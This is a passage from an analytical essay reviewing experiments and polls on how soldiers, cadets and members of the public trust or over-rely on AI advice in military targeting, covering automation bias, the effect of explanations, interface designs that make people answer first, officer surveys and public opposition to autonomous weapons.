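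The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this figure probably does not measure distrust. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which roughly 520 (about 44 per cent) came with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only advice that contradicted a cadet's first answer, yet their analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

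Cadets made little distinction between AI and human advisers, but they changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues still take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. But the cadets were relying on a claim about a test record they couldn't see, and an arms supplier could make the same claim.

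*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers were asked to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees shot when they should have.

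The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have disregarded all the labels. The experiment, with only 81 people, was also too small to rule out a modest effect. But it suggests that labeling a rifle helps soldiers little when they can already see it.

### Volunteers who believed a random robot

People are much easier to mislead when they cannot look again at what they are judging. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone campaign with 135 students and then with 423 online volunteers. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could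 change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their answer 58 per cent of the time and online volunteers 67 per cent. The students were right in 72 per cent of trials at first, but in only 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. The online volunteers' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. Whether the robot looked or talked like a person made little difference. People still changed their answer 65 per cent of the time when the machine only displayed its answers in a text box.

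Participants were slightly less foolish than this suggests. Most were unsure of what they had seen, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It is sensible to defer to a better observer when unsure, but participants assumed without evidence that the robot was one. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice to kill was somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

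The aircraft task that the cadets later did comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after hearing advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

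Horowitz and Kahn compare this to how beginners in many fields become overconfident. The study does not show that a short course on AI makes officers too trusting, because the researchers did not assign anyone to take one, and people who follow AI closely differ from others in many ways. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time.

### From a simulation to a real strike

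These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an officer can trust software less than she trusts an analyst and still trust it too much. The Israeli study compared trust in software with trust in human analysts, while Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a machine disagreed with them.

The studies also differed in what people could check. The Australian trainees could see what the stranger was carrying, whereas Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of a symbol. An officer watching a truck through a good camera is in much the same position as the trainees, while one given a name drawn from phone records is closer to the volunteers.

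Experiments on online volunteers can show that people tend to follow machine advice, but not how strong that tendency is in a trained crew under fire. Training can weaken or strengthen it. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system without question. A 12-minute survey also leaves out fear, exhaustion and the memory of a dead friend. Participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues knew that nobody would die, although they were shown pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike, and most took the task seriously.

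Long experience with good software is just as hard to simulate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more errors from over-relying on aids that were always highly accurate than on aids whose accuracy varied. In most of the experiments with soldiers and volunteers, people received only about a dozen pieces of advice, and much of it was wrong. An officer who has seen the drone's network correctly identify 500 trucks in a row has much better reason to relax, and may be looking elsewhere when the bakery van appears.

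Staff can also rely too much on software because they are ordered to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than the psychology of the staff. Israeli personnel distrusted an AI in an experiment, yet Israeli officers reportedly spent seconds on each of Lavender's names, perhaps because their superiors had already decided that the list was good enough.

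People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What explanations changed

In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the AI and trust in human analysts. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features also made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging, but closing the gap is an improvement only if the software's targets are as good as the analysts'. If they are worse, participants were right to trust the AI less, and the explanations made them less cautious than they should have been.

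To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to measure separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues did this in 2021 with online volunteers, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered questions from the American law school admission test. An AI that was about as accurate as the volunteers advised them. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

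In targeting, that would mean more strikes on both lawful and mistaken targets. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 80 of them lawful and 20 mistaken. The figures below are invented, but the middle row shows the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found.

| | Lawful targets approved (of 80) | Mistakes approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 60 | 15 |
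| Explanation that helps the officer judge | 60 | 6 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officer approves more lawful targets, but she also approves three more mistaken ones, and one in five of her strikes is still a mistake. She is more willing to strike but no better at telling a gun barrel from a drainpipe. An army that measured only how often officers accepted the software's advice would count this as a success.

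A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference on average.

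If the drone's network were better than its officers at recognising military trucks, asking an officer to confirm each label might therefore make the labels less accurate. This would undermine the case for human approval if its only purpose were to prevent mistakes, but it matters less to Asaro's argument that a human should decide however well the machine performs. The experiments also scored people on the same narrow task as the AI. An officer's approval may be useful because the officer can take into account things the network does not process, such as the twenty people queuing outside the bakery.

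An online fact-checking experiment helps explain these losses. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. People also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident, so the same person can underuse the AI in doubtful cases and check too little in apparently clear ones.

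These findings do not prove that every explanation is useless, because experimenters have used the word "explanation" for very different things. A list of a suspect's calls would give an officer new facts to check, but coloured words in a beer review only show what influenced the software. The experiments suggest that an officer should be more cautious about an explanation that merely makes a score look reasonable, and such an explanation may not even describe how the software produced the score.

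### Making people think first

Some designs reduce over-reliance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones, with an AI's help. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted less of the wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They still accepted some, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

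Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures for decisions to kill. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Answering first may have helped somewhat, which the study could not measure without a comparison group that heard the robot first, but this clearly was not enough for people who had no way to check.

Checking seems to matter most. Drawing on Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Kahn and colleagues write that the most effective designs make people question an output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A good design for the advisory drone might hide the 0.91 until the officer has looked at the picture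 and typed what she sees. If she types "van, bread rack" and the software then displays "military truck", she has a specific disagreement to resolve.

If an officer who handles 80 names an hour spends another 30 seconds on each to form her own view first, she can handle only 48, and the army must either add officers or accept fewer targets. Armies buy such software largely for its speed, so a commander will be tempted to remove this safeguard as soon as names begin to pile up. Where officers have only eight seconds for a decision, they may have no time for it at all.

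The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found for saving time in fact-checking was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and send people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. A drone built on this principle might attack without asking whenever the score was above 0.90 and leave the doubtful vehicles to an officer. That would be efficient if high scores were nearly always right, but the officer would never see a vehicle wrongly scored above 0.90, such as the bakery van. Fact-checkers can also adjust the policy once they learn whether a claim was true, which is harder for an army.

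### What officers say they trust

In October 2023 the US Army scholar Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, as reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents read descriptions of imaginary systems with randomly varied features and the researcher estimates how much each feature changes their answers. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

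These findings are about results and control, not about whether anyone could explain a recommendation. They fit Wood's view that soldiers mainly want to know when a weapon works. But officers may care about explanations even if a survey doesn't show it, particularly if they assume that human control includes knowing what the software is doing.

American officers are also less enthusiastic about AI than some critics suppose. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a power of similar strength. Similarly, West Point cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 27 points. The questions were about AI in general, and cadets who doubt a chatbot may still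 trust a missile seeker.

### What the public objects to

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries how they felt about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos told them that such weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the time. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll. In a nearly identical poll in 23 countries in January 2017, 56 per cent were opposed.

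Ipsos also gave opponents a list of possible concerns. Two thirds chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and just over half chose "unaccountable". The moral objection would apply even to a machine whose reasons were all public. Someone worried about opacity might have chosen "unaccountable", but so might someone who expected generals to escape punishment. The poll is therefore good evidence that many people object to machines killing, but it does little to show whether they object to killings no one can explain.

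A pollster could separate the objection to opacity from other objections by describing the same weapon to two groups, telling one that officers can read the reason for each attack and the other that nobody can. If opposition were equally strong in both groups, opacity would contribute little to it. *Beyond Killer Robots* distinguishes opposition based on principle from opposition based on effects, which is a useful start, but opacity could contribute to either.

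People's answers also depend on the circumstances they imagine. In 2016 Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups might build them, and much more willing to use them to protect American troops. The 61 per cent may therefore not be a settled judgement, and defence ministries may overestimate support if they rely on polls that mention only the soldiers a weapon might save.

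Public opinion has some legal relevance because, under Additional Protocol I, people remain protected by, among other things, "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Campaigners cite polls as evidence of this conscience, but lawyers disagree about how much force the phrase has. Conscience presumably requires some reflection, so a quick answer to an online question is at best weak evidence of it.

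A majority can also be mistaken about what is right, so the moral premise could be true even in a country where most people had stopped caring about it. Polls are better evidence of what citizens will accept from their own armies, though much weaker evidence of what the people under the drones would accept. The Ipsos poll did not include Afghanistan, Yemen or Gaza.
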